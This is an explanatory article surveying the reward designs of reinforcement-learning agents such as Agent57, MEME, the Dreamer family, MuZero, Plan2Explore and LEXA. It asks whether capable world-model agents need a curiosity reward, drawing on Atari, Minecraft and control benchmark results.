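### What Agent57 changed

Agent57 keeps the Never Give Up reward and changes how the agent learns from it. First, it estimates the two kinds of return with separate networks:

Q = Q_extrinsic + β × Q_intrinsic

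Q is the return the agent expects after taking a given action. In theory, the split leads to the same best policy as a single network trained on the total reward, but in practice it lets each network adapt to the size and variability of its own reward. Badia and colleagues showed the benefit in a room containing one coin, which was worth 1 point and ended the episode. A policy that maximises points goes straight to the coin, whereas one that weights novelty heavily avoids it and visits every other square. As the researchers raised the weight on novelty, the single network increasingly failed to learn the direct route, but the separate networks still learned it. With the same change, Never Give Up went from a heavy defeat in Surround to a near-perfect win.

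Second, each of the 32 policies has its own curiosity weight β and discount factor γ. The discount factors range from 0.99 to 0.9999, while the highest in Never Give Up was 0.997. Agent57 makes about 15 decisions per second of game time. If we treat 1 − γ as the chance that the game ends at each step, the expected lifetime is about 7 seconds at γ = 0.99 and 11 minutes at γ = 0.9999. The most curious policies have the shortest horizons, since novelty rewards arrive constantly, and the policy with β = 0 has the longest.

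Third, Agent57 learns which pair to use through a bandit algorithm, named after the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The bandit picks one of the 32 pairs at the start of each episode, and the agent uses it throughout. Half the time the choice is random. Otherwise the bandit favours pairs with a high average score over the last 160 episodes, after adding an allowance for pairs it has rarely tried.

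The bandit's own reward is the undiscounted game score, with no bonus for novelty. If one pair averages 400 points and one that weights novelty more heavily averages 250, the bandit favors the first, even if the second visits twice as many rooms. Apart from its random picks, the bandit favors exploratory policies only where exploring raises their own score. It gives them no credit for discoveries that only help another policy score later. The random picks keep some exploratory episodes in the training data.

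The bandit's choices varied by game and over time. In Hero, it generally chose a high curiosity weight and a short horizon throughout training. In Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and James Bond, it started with curious policies and moved towards less curious ones with longer horizons. This resembles Byrnes's suggestion that an AGI would need a curiosity drive early in training and could probably do without it later. The match is partial because Agent57 returned to the best-scoring pair of curiosity weight and horizon even when the curiosity weight was high.

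Finally, the researchers lengthened the training sequences from 80 steps to 160, which helps the network connect an action with a much later result.

### Which games needed curiosity?

Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames. The last game it passed was Skiing, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. Its final Skiing score was −4,203, slightly above the human benchmark of −4,337, with a standard deviation of about 600.

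Badia and colleagues also gave R2D2 a bandit that chose between discount factors, to find out which parts of the design mattered. This version had no curiosity reward, and it beat the human on 54 games. The table compares average scores on the games where the agents differed most.

| Game | Human | R2D2 | R2D2 with bandit | Never Give Up | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 2,667 | 3,000 | 19,094 | 9,352 |
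| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | 0 | 15,334 | 18,756 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 18,765 | 40,700 | 100,314 | 79,716 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −17,798 | −3,851 | −24,271 | −4,203 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 11,248 | 67,306 | 7,254 | 44,200 |
| Surround | 6.5 | 10 | 10 | −9.3 | 9.5 |

Agent57 needed curiosity only in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. It wasn't needed in Venture, where MuZero failed, since even the original R2D2 scored 2,048 there without it. The score gap in Private Eye also looks larger than it is, because the game gives few but large rewards. After about 40,000 points, only two rewards are left to find, each worth around 30,000.

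Skiing needed a longer horizon. A variant of R2D2 scored −14,576 with its usual discount and −4,596 with a fixed discount of 0.9999, almost matching the human score. The higher discount made learning unstable across the full set of games, so it helps to let a bandit choose the discount. Never Give Up with separate networks but no bandit still did worse than random play at Skiing, although it did well on the three games that needed curiosity. In Solaris, longer training sequences made the biggest difference, raising the same R2D2 variant's score from 6,566 to 52,501.

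A longer horizon can change what an agent does even when the reward stays the same. In James Bond, R2D2 without the bandit learned to clear the game and scored about 30,000. With the bandit, it learned to delay the end of the game and keep collecting points, scoring about 140,000.

Curiosity also seems to have lowered Agent57's average score. R2D2 with the bandit averaged 5,462% of the human score over all 57 games, compared with 4,766% for Agent57, and it did better on both Skiing and Solaris. The comparison is imperfect because the two agents differ in more than curiosity. But developers who wanted the highest average could reasonably have left curiosity out, whereas Agent57's developers needed it because they aimed to pass the benchmark on every game.

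This gives limited support to Byrnes's forecast about curiosity. The developers combined a task score with a curiosity reward, as he expects, and on three games they could not have reached their goal without the curiosity reward. They also built a mechanism that drops curiosity when it lowers the score. No term in the reward depends on how another player fares, but this is weak evidence because the only other players in these games are built-in opponents.

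### MEME and the reward it kept

Two years later, another DeepMind team built MEME, an agent that needed 200 times less play than Agent57. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) reports that MEME beat the human score on all 57 games after 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. On Skiing, it needed 721 times less play than Agent57, and its final score of −3,273 was almost the best possible.

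MEME still uses the Never Give Up bonus as its intrinsic reward, with the same episodic memory. Its RND multiplier differs only in how it scales the error. The bonus's maximum weight fell from 0.3 to 0.1, and the number of policies fell from 32 to 16. The bandit still learns from the game score alone.

The savings came mostly from better learning algorithms. Agent57 trained only the policy that had played an episode, whereas MEME trains all 16 policies on every episode. MEME also learns from its own latest estimates of future reward instead of those of an older, more stable copy of the network. To keep learning stable, it ignores updates that would push an estimate too far from the older copy's. Removing this combination hurt the agent more than any other change the researchers tested. Once learning was more stable, a single combined estimate for points and novelty worked about as well as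 separate ones.

Kapturowski and colleagues kept the curiosity bonus because agents without it failed certain games. They note that the agents with the highest average scores, including MuZero, all do poorly on hard exploration games such as Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge. They did not test MEME without the bonus, so the R2D2 comparison is still the best evidence that the bonus was necessary. MEME's progress fits that evidence, since after 200 million frames it had beaten the human benchmark on 54 games, and the three left were again Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye.

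The bonus was less reliable when the games were slightly random. With sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, MEME needed 505 million frames to pass the benchmark on every game. Its final score on Pitfall! fell from 46,735 to 7,821, with a standard deviation of about 17,000. The researchers attribute a slight fall in average scores across the games to the embedding, which learns by predicting the agent's actions. With sticky actions, the recorded action is sometimes not the one the game carried out.

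### Where Atari stands now

Beating someone with two hours' practice falls far short of mastering a game. Human world records average about 123,000% on the human-normalised scale, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*. On SABER, a measure that sets those records at 100%, the best agent averaged 76.67%. In *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, Fan and Xiao (2022) reported an agent that broke 22 world records within 200 million frames, but still argued that truly superhuman Atari play was far off. Their agent learns how randomly to act in order to collect the most useful experience. They argue that Agent57 needs so much data because it spends too much effort reaching unseen situations, regardless of their value.

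The Never Give Up reward is still hard to use in practice because it needs so much data. Hou and colleagues re-implemented the original agent and ran it on Montezuma's Revenge for 50 million steps, and it scored no points. With their own learning-progress reward, an agent scored within 20 million steps. The test is weak evidence of what Never Give Up can eventually achieve, since the original agent trained for 35 billion frames, but few researchers can afford that much training.

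Recent work on the hardest games has moved novelty out of the main agent's reward. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, from Google Research, runs many copies of a game with random actions for a few steps at a time. Copies that die restart from the position of the survivor with the most points or, if there is a tie, the highest RND error. A second phase trains an agent to reproduce the best routes, starting near the end of each and working backwards, as Salimans and Chen did with a human recording. RND error is not a reward here, because no agent learns to seek it. Among methods without game-specific knowledge, this one achieved the best results on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture, and its search needed about a tenth as much play as standard curiosity methods. However, the search has to return to earlier positions, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical for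 a robot.

Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, kept intrinsic reward but used it only to train skills. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns features of the game that it can influence and that change slowly as it plays, such as which region of the map it is in. It trains two skills for each feature, one to increase it and one to decrease it. If the feature rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the first skill gets a reward of 0.3 and the second gets −0.3. The main network chooses between these skills and ordinary joystick moves, and its only reward is game points.

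Wayfarer has the best results on ten especially difficult Atari games among agents that learn from a single running copy of the game. Its largest gains came in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two of the three games where Agent57 needed curiosity. The main network appears to rely on the skills when it is at the edge of what it has explored, and to return to ordinary moves as each area becomes familiar.

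## What are Dreamer and other world-model agents rewarded for?

Agent57 has no world model, so it learns only from games it has played. The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, also learn from experience simulated by their world model. Their design is closer to the brain-like AGI Byrnes describes, but their reward is simpler than Agent57's, consisting only of the task reward.

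The third version, DreamerV3, is best known for finding diamonds in Minecraft without human data. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and 3D mazes. It matched or beat most of the specialised agents they compared it with. Nearly all the rewards came with the benchmarks, so the researchers could concentrate on how to maximise them.

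### DreamerV3's world model

DreamerV3 trains three components while it plays: a world model, a critic that estimates values and an actor that chooses actions. The world model's encoder compresses the current image into a short code. A sequence model keeps a memory of earlier codes and actions, and a dynamics predictor uses this memory to predict the next code before the image arrives. Three more networks use the memory and the code to reconstruct the image and estimate the reward and whether the episode will continue.

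All of these parts learn by reducing a single loss:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

The prediction loss, L_pred, measures the error in the reconstructed image, the predicted reward and the estimate of whether the episode continues. The dynamics loss, L_dyn, trains the dynamics predictor to match the encoder's codes. The representation loss, L_rep, trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. If this went too far, the codes would be easy to predict because they contained no information. To prevent this, the researchers switch off the last two losses whenever the mismatch between the predicted codes and the encoder's codes falls below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits.

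The reward predictor learns from the rewards the agent has received in the real environment. It represents them on a roughly logarithmic scale, so the same network can handle a game that gives single points and one that gives thousands. It starts training by predicting zero everywhere, because an untrained predictor can otherwise output large random rewards, which delays learning.

### What the actor maximises

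The actor learns entirely from imagined play. Starting from a stored moment, it chooses an action, the world model predicts the result and the reward, and the process repeats for about 15 steps, or about one second of play in Atari. The critic estimates the rewards that would come after that.

Dreamer combines the predicted rewards with the critic's estimates to calculate a return for each imagined step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula in this form:

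R_t = r_t + γ × ((1 − λ) × v_{t+1} + λ × R_{t+1})

Here r_t is the predicted reward, v_{t+1} is the critic's estimate for the next state and R_{t+1} is the return from the next step onwards. DreamerV3 sets γ to 0.997 and λ to 0.95. Suppose the predicted reward is 0, the critic's estimate for the next state is 2 and the return from that state is 3. The return for the current step is then 0.997 × (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 3) ≈ 2.94.

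The actor learns by maximising the following quantity, summed over the imagined steps:

(R_t − v_t) / max(1, S) × log π(a_t | s_t) + η × H

The first part of the formula makes an action more likely if its return exceeds the critic's estimate for the current state, and less likely if it falls short. It divides the difference by S, the range of returns from the 5th to the 95th percentile, or by 1 if S is smaller than 1. If S is 400, an action that beats the estimate by 40 gets a weight of 0.1. The minimum divisor of 1 keeps the formula from magnifying small errors into strong preferences when returns vary little, such as when S is 0.2.

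The second part is the entropy bonus. H measures how varied the actor's choices are, and η is 0.0003. With Atari's 18 joystick actions, H is at most ln 18 ≈ 2.89, so the bonus is never more than about 0.0009, while normalised returns range over roughly 0 to 1. If one of two actions has a normalised return just 0.001 higher than the other, the best trade-off is to choose it about 28 times as often. The bonus matters mainly when no action is expected to earn more than another. The actor then drifts towards random choices, which may eventually lead to a reward.

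DreamerV3 maximises predicted task reward, with an entropy bonus that gives it a slight preference for varied actions. The bonus is not part of the return, so the critic assigns no value to reaching states where the actor will behave more randomly. The return also includes no reward for novelty, prediction error or information gained.

### Why prediction loss is not a drive

Dreamer uses prediction error only as a loss for training its world model, not as a reward for the actor. The actor would therefore gain no reward by watching a noisy television or by avoiding one. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes the same separation, in which the world model learns how the environment works regardless of the task, and the actor and critic use what it learns to pursue the task.

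If every reward were zero, the world model would still learn to predict images. But only the entropy bonus would train the actor, which would end up acting at random, as in Byrnes's example of MuZero.

Hafner and colleagues trained two restricted versions of DreamerV3 on 14 tasks to test where its useful knowledge comes from. In one version, errors in predicting rewards and values could not change the model's internal representation of the environment, and in the other, errors in reconstructing images could not. Performance depended mostly on learning from images, although learning from rewards and values also helped on some tasks. Both versions still had a reward to maximise, so the experiment tests how the agent learns to represent its environment, not whether reward is necessary.

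The result fits Byrnes's view that a large learning system can learn most of what it knows from scratch while a small reward function steers it. It also removes one possible reason for adding curiosity, since an agent with a sparse reward can still learn a great deal from every image. But Dreamer can only learn from images it encounters, and its objective doesn't reward it for finding new ones.

### The cost in hard exploration

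*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of DreamerV3, reports Atari results that show where this causes trouble. The three agents in the table each trained for 200 million frames, and none had a curiosity reward. PPO has no world model.

| Game | Random play | Human | PPO | MuZero | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 2,368 | 0 | 1,852 |
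| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 73 | 100 | 26,432 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,926 | −30,000 | −29,965 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 2,368 | 5,860 | 5,851 |

DreamerV3 scored far below the human level on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, the three games where Agent57 needed curiosity. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored below PPO, so a world model alone does not make an agent good at finding distant rewards. Its failures in Skiing and Solaris probably have more to do with delayed reward, which was also the main difficulty for earlier agents.

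We can't attribute the whole shortfall to the missing curiosity reward, because 200 million frames is a short training run for these games. Even MEME, which has a curiosity reward, needed more frames than that to beat the human on any of the three, and this comparison includes no longer run of DreamerV3.

Deep Sea, a simpler test from a set of small diagnostic tasks called BSuite, gives clearer evidence. Like Salimans and Chen's cliff path, it requires the agent to make the right choice at every step to reach the only treasure. DreamerV3 scored 0 out of 1, while an agent called Boot DQN scored 1. Boot DQN trains several value networks and follows one of them for a whole episode, so it follows a consistent plan instead of switching at random at every step. Across BSuite's exploration tasks, DreamerV3 scored 0.01 and Boot DQN 0.68. Boot DQN has no curiosity reward either, so the problem can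 be solved without one.

As with Agent57, developers who care mainly about average performance may not mind these failures. DreamerV3 had the higher average across BSuite, at 66% against 60%. Its median Atari score was 830% of the human benchmark, compared with 693% for MuZero.

### How Dreamer 4 learns from recordings

Dreamer 4 avoids much of the exploration problem by learning from recordings of people who already know where the rewards are. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set out to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without letting the agent play the game during training. They wanted agents to be able to learn from recordings first because training a robot in the real world can be slow, and a partly trained robot can be dangerous. They used 2,541 hours of Minecraft play, including mouse and keyboard actions, that OpenAI had collected from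 paid contractors.

Training has three phases. In the first, a world model with 2 billion parameters learns to predict video. One part compresses each frame, and another learns to recover clean versions of the compressed frames from noisy ones, given the earlier frames and the player's actions. The finished model runs fast enough for a person to play inside it. One player completed 14 of 16 tasks there, such as building a wall and riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model tested.

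In the second phase, the researchers add a policy and a reward predictor. They define 20 tasks, such as mining a log, crafting a stone pickaxe and mining a diamond, and use the dataset's event records to assign a sparse binary reward when a player completes one. The agent receives a label for the current task. The policy learns to copy what the players did, and the reward predictor learns when the task earns a reward. The task label cannot influence the video predictions directly. If it could, the world model might learn to predict a diamond whenever the label is for mining a diamond, whatever the agent does.

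The third phase is reinforcement learning in imagination. The world model starts from a recorded moment and generates a possible continuation, with the policy choosing the actions. The reward predictor scores the result, and a new value network estimates later rewards. The large video model stays fixed while the policy and value networks learn.

The policy's loss has two main ingredients. The first raises the probability of actions that did at least as well as the value network's estimate and lowers the probability of those that did worse. It ignores the size of the difference, so tasks with large returns do not dominate those with small ones. The second is a penalty for straying from a frozen copy of the policy that imitates people:

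penalty = 0.3 × KL(π ‖ π_human)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from those of the copy. Suppose the copy would jump 10% of the time and the new policy jumps 50% of the time. The divergence is then about 0.51 and the penalty 0.15. If the copy would jump only 0.1% of the time, the penalty rises to about 0.83. The policy can still improve on human play, but actions that people almost never took must increase expected reward by more to outweigh the penalty.

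This penalty replaces DreamerV3's entropy bonus. Up to a constant, an entropy bonus is equivalent to a penalty for straying from a policy that chooses every action equally often. Without reward, DreamerV3 therefore drifts towards random actions, whereas Dreamer 4 stays close to what a contractor would probably have done. Neither the entropy bonus nor the penalty rewards discovery.

### Dreamer 4's results

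The agent then played 1,000 test episodes in the real game, each lasting up to an hour and starting in a random world with an empty inventory. The table shows the share of episodes in which each agent obtained an item. The first three agents only imitated people, and the last also learned by reinforcement in imagination.

| Item | Imitation from scratch | Imitation with world model, no task labels | Imitation with world model and task labels | Dreamer 4 |
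|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 38.4% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 1.2% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning had little effect on the success rate for the stone pickaxe but raised the rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. It also cut the average time to reach the iron pickaxe in successful episodes from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. Only the full agent found diamonds, in about seven of the thousand episodes.

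The other columns show how much the agent depends on its preparation. Pretraining on video raised the iron pickaxe rate from 0.6% to 16.9% without any reinforcement learning. An imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a general model trained on far more images and text, reached only 11.2%. The task labels mattered just as much, since the agent with a world model but no labels almost never made an iron pickaxe.

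During the test, the labels came from a list of 25 instructions that the researchers wrote by hand. The list starts with mining 10 logs, crafting 20 planks, and making and placing a crafting table, and it ends with mining diamonds. Dreamer 4 therefore had to learn how to carry out each step, but it didn't have to work out which steps lead to a diamond.

### What the human data replaces

The recordings help in ways that a curiosity reward otherwise might. They show places and events that an agent pressing keys at random would rarely reach, so the world model can learn about iron and diamonds without anyone rewarding the agent for finding them. Half of the training clips also show a player completing one of the 20 tasks, so imagined play can start close to a reward. Salimans and Chen used a human recording of Montezuma's Revenge for a similar purpose.

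The world model can learn much of this knowledge without recordings of the players' actions. When Hafner and colleagues gave it all the video but only 100 hours of actions, it achieved 85% to 100% of the gain in prediction accuracy that came from having all the actions, depending on the measure. This suggests that developers could train later agents largely on ordinary internet video. They would still need a way to tell the agent which events earn reward. The researchers list the automatic discovery of intermediate goals as future work, so they do not see the handwritten list as permanent.

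Dreamer 4 weakens the case that a capable agent needs a curiosity reward, but only for tasks that people have already recorded. Byrnes's argument is about an AGI that starts out knowing nothing, whereas Dreamer 4 begins reinforcement learning after training on thousands of hours of recorded human play. Dreamer 4 would be stronger evidence against his forecast if developers could give a brain-like AGI a similar start. For a task no human has performed, they would have no such recordings to replace exploration.

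Learning without access to the game also carries a risk. Dreamer 4 maximises the output of a learned reward predictor inside a learned world model, and errors in either could cause it to learn the wrong behaviour. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* calls this problem model exploitation. Dreamer 4's world model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and imagined inventory items sometimes change over time. If an imagined stone turned into a diamond, for example, the agent could earn reward for a plan that fails in the real game.

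The human penalty reduces this risk by keeping the policy near familiar behaviour. The researchers also trained the video predictions on both ordinary and successful clips during pretraining. When they added the policy and reward predictor, they trained the video predictions on ordinary clips alone. Training them mainly on successes could have made the model too optimistic about what the agent's actions achieve.

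### MuZero, EfficientZero and TD-MPC2

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which plans by searching through possible futures before each move. Its model learns to predict the reward, the value and the moves that the search will favour. In Atari, the reward is the game's points. In the board games, it comes only at the end and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

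MuZero's search uses a bonus that resembles curiosity but is not a reward. The bonus helps determine which imagined move MuZero examines next, and it shrinks as MuZero examines the same move more often. Because the bonus depends on visit counts within a single search, MuZero earns nothing extra for entering an unfamiliar room in the real game. The bonus also doesn't change the value the search calculates for a given line of play.

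MuZero explores the real Atari games by sometimes choosing a move that its search examined less often. If the search visited one move 40 times and another 10 times, MuZero chooses the first 80% of the time early in training and 99.6% of the time by the end, because the researchers gradually reduce the randomness. This exploration is enough for many games, but MuZero scored 0 on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! even after 20 billion frames, a hundred times as many as in the DreamerV3 comparison.

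MuZero trains its model only to predict rewards, values and moves, not to redraw the screen as Dreamer does, so a game with few rewards gives it little to learn from. EfficientZero, a later version described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021), also trains the model's prediction of its next internal state to match the state it computes from the next real image. This consistency loss improves the model but is not part of the reward.

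EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each one. In Pong, for example, it is easy to predict that a motionless player will soon lose the point but hard to predict exactly when. With these changes and a correction for outdated experience, the agent averaged 194.3% of the human score on a set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. The changes made learning much faster while keeping the same reward as MuZero.

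TD-MPC2 applies similar ideas to simulated robots. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, tested it on 104 tasks, such as making a humanoid walk and picking up objects. At each step, the agent samples many short sequences of movements and gives each one a score:

score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴQ

The r terms are predicted task rewards, and Q is the estimated return after the end of the sequence. The agent shifts its samples towards the sequences with the highest scores, carries out the first action of the resulting plan and plans again. A separate policy suggests some of the sequences. Its training includes an entropy bonus to keep the suggestions varied, but the score contains only task reward. Hansen and colleagues also trained a single agent on 80 of these tasks, using a learned label for each, much as Dreamer 4 uses task labels.

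### Successors since Dreamer 4

Newt, a 2026 successor to TD-MPC2, learns hundreds of tasks with a single world model that also takes language as input. According to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Newt learns to predict rewards and values together with the effects of its actions, and it plans as TD-MPC2 does. DreamerV3's method remains a reference point in robotics. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on agile flight by small drones, presents it as a representative way to train an agent on imagined rewards.

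Other researchers are trying to reduce the errors that arise when an agent trains inside a fixed world model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes *World-VLA-Loop*, which improves robot policies inside a model that predicts future video and a binary reward. As the policy changes, it reaches situations that were rare in the original data, where a fixed model fails most often. The method therefore adds the updated policy's experience to the model's training data. This corrects the model in situations the policy already reaches, but a reward for completing the task does not encourage the policy to seek out situations where the model is wrong.

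## Does a world-model agent need a curiosity reward?

DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 get no reward for novelty, so a capable world-model agent doesn't always need a curiosity reward. But DreamerV3 did badly on the games where points are hardest to find, and Dreamer 4 learned from people who already knew how to find diamonds in Minecraft. Whether a brain-like AGI would need a curiosity reward depends largely on how it would first find other rewards.

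### Built in or learned?

Byrnes expects an AGI to need a curiosity reward only until it has learned that looking for new information works. He also sees a reason to remove the reward after that, and gives the example of an AI that cares about him but hesitates to save him from a burning house because it is curious about how people behave on fire.

In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, the essayist Gwern doubts that developers need to build in curiosity, and argues that a neural network will learn to be curious if and only if curiosity raises its reward. For that to happen, the environment must contain things the agent couldn't have known in advance, but not so much randomness that information becomes useless. The agent must also be able to remember what it finds, act on it and live long enough for what it learns to make up for the effort of exploring. Gwern notes that plants are never curious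 and that the young are more curious than the old.

Software also avoids some of the limits that make animals explore. A kitten has to practise pouncing because it can't copy an adult cat's brain. A robot cat could start with the weights of a trained one and adjust to its new body in seconds. Robots could also pool their experience, train in simulation or learn from the many videos of people trying things. If a population of robots did have to explore, Gwern thinks the best method might look like the opposite of curiosity. Each robot would act on one hypothesis about the world until it succeeded or destroyed itself, and the shared model would learn from the outcome. Boot DQN, which solved Deep Sea without a curiosity reward, similarly follows one of its value networks for a whole episode.

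Even if later robot cats are copies of a trained one, the first still has to learn to pounce. Random movements may be enough for this if rewards are common. If rewards are rare, the network may never get the one that would teach it to explore. Of Gwern's alternatives, human data addresses this problem most directly, because the agent can learn from it where the rewards are.

The LessWrong post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* distinguishes curious behaviour from valuing curiosity for its own sake. An AI may have to notice surprises and work out their causes, but it could do this purely to achieve its other goals. Byrnes holds the same view of a mature AGI. One commenter agreed that a superintelligence could use planning to produce curious behaviour, but asked "how do you get there?" They expect powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default, because such drives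 add to the reward signal and let an AI improve through free play.

A curiosity reward can also train a policy to explore new environments without changing its weights. Elmoznino and colleagues train such a policy in many environments, rewarding it for how much an observation improves a model's predictions of everything that follows. They prove that this reward approaches the true information gain over long runs in settings such as choosing experiments, where the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state. The policy learns to explore, as Gwern expects, but it does so because the researchers reward it for information.

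### Plan2Explore: exploring before the task is known

In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) added curiosity to an early version of Dreamer. Their agent, Plan2Explore, first explores without any task reward. Its world model learns from whatever the agent encounters, while five small networks learn to predict a compressed form of the next image. The agent's reward is the disagreement among the five predictions.

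The agent can calculate disagreement for steps it has only imagined, so its actor can practise in the world model and learn to head for unfamiliar places several steps away. A model-free curious agent discovers that a place is novel only after reaching it, when it is already less novel.

The researchers then supply a reward function for a task. They use it to label the stored experience, train a reward predictor on the labels and train a new actor in imagination. This actor can attempt the task without practicing it in the real environment, an approach called zero-shot control.

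The table shows zero-shot scores out of 1,000 on simulated control tasks. The agents received only camera images and explored for 3.5 million steps. Dreamer, in the last column, received the task reward throughout.

| Task | Random exploration | Prediction error | Plan2Explore | Dreamer with task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah: run | 1 | 496 | 784 | 889 |
| Pendulum: swing up | 17 | 57 | 793 | 829 |
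| Quadruped: walk | 130 | 368 | 183 | 921 |
| Finger: turn (hard) | 464 | 290 | 271 | 436 |
| Average of 20 tasks | 342 | 489 | 564 | 695 |

Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average score without access to the tasks during exploration. Curiosity helped most on tasks where random movements achieve almost nothing, such as those with the cheetah and the pendulum. On the finger-turning task, random exploration led to a higher score than either curiosity reward. Dreamer's higher average suggests that developers who know the task in advance are usually better off rewarding it directly.

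The imagined practice also mattered. In a test on eight tasks, the agents explored for a million steps and then practised the task for 150,000. Plan2Explore averaged a score of 644, but a version that could plan only one step ahead averaged 259.

The best argument for a curiosity reward is that it helps when the task changes. The researchers trained Dreamer to make the cheetah run forward, then used its world model to train actors for running backward and for flipping in either direction. These actors did about as badly as actors trained on data from random exploration, because the reward for running forward had led Dreamer to collect experience that was of little use for the other tasks. Plan2Explore's world model worked well for all four tasks.

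### LEXA: practising goals of its own

*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) kept Plan2Explore's curiosity reward and added a second policy. Its agent, LEXA, has an explorer that seeks disagreement and an achiever that practises reaching images chosen at random from the agent's experience. After training, a user can show LEXA a picture of the desired result, such as a kitchen with the cabinet open, and the achiever tries to bring it about without further learning.

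The achiever needs its own reward. Mendonca and colleagues tried rewarding it for how similar the current state was to the goal in the world model's representation. This worked well when the goal was a body pose. In the kitchen, it led the robot to match its arm position to the picture and ignore the objects. They then trained another network to predict how many steps separate two images, and rewarded the achiever for reducing that number. A misplaced arm takes only a few steps to correct, so this reward puts more weight on the objects.

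With the step-based reward, LEXA reached 37.5% of the kitchen goals, compared with 6.0% for the similarity reward and 0.23% for the best earlier method. The full test had 40 goals in four simulated environments. Two of the earlier methods used LEXA's explorer and still reached none of the kitchen goals, so good exploration was not enough. But without the explorer, the agent failed to discover the more interesting tasks in a block-moving environment.

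*Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) improves on LEXA's random choice of practice goals. Its agent chooses goals that are good starting points for further exploration, much as Go-Explore returns to a place before exploring from it.

LEXA didn't need a separate reward for opening a cabinet, which would save developers a lot of work if they wanted an agent to do hundreds of tasks. Developers still had to write both of LEXA's rewards, and a picture of the goal takes the place of a task score.

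### Comparing 24 intrinsic rewards

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, by a group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, compares far more rewards than earlier studies. The researchers tested 24 intrinsic rewards in Dreamer, one at a time. Nine were for curiosity, four for state entropy and eleven for competency, including empowerment and skill discovery. In skill discovery, the agent picks a numbered skill at random and typically earns reward if another network can identify the skill from the agent's behaviour.

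The agent received no task reward during exploration. The intrinsic reward could affect the world model only by changing what experience the agent collected, so the researchers could judge each reward by how useful that experience was. They also compared three ways of learning to represent observations. DreamerV3 reconstructs the current observation, NE-Dreamer predicts the encoding of the next one, and R2-Dreamer matches its internal state to the encoding of the current one.

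The agents explored for a million steps on each of 25 control tasks, where they sensed mainly the state of their own joints. They also explored for 5 million steps in Craftax, a Minecraft-like game that they had to learn from images. Players gather resources and make tools, and the task reward comes from achievements such as crafting a stone pickaxe.

Curiosity rewards did best overall in both settings. On the control tasks, many intrinsic rewards led to zero-shot scores as high as those of an agent trained on the task. In Craftax, the best intrinsic reward reached only 51% of a task-trained agent's score, and many of the entropy and competency rewards were no better than random exploration. The best Craftax results came from the version of Dreamer that reconstructs images.

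The researchers then trained the agents on Craftax with its task reward. They kept each world model and its stored experience but reset the networks that learn the task. After 500,000 steps, the agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch, which needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. Gwern cites Agent57 as an example of an architecture with built-in drives that never seems to lead to progress, but Agent57's curiosity reward is the same Never Give Up used here.

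The comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration. If we include them, the curious agent needed 5.5 million steps, so training on the task from the start would have been quicker for Craftax alone. Exploring first makes sense if the same world model will serve several tasks, or if experience with a task reward is much harder to collect, as it might be when a person has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

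The sequence resembles the one Byrnes describes, with curiosity early in training and a task reward later, but the researchers made the switch themselves. Byrnes thinks an agent would no longer need the curiosity reward once it had learned to seek information as a means to other ends, and the researchers did not test whether this agent had learned to do so.

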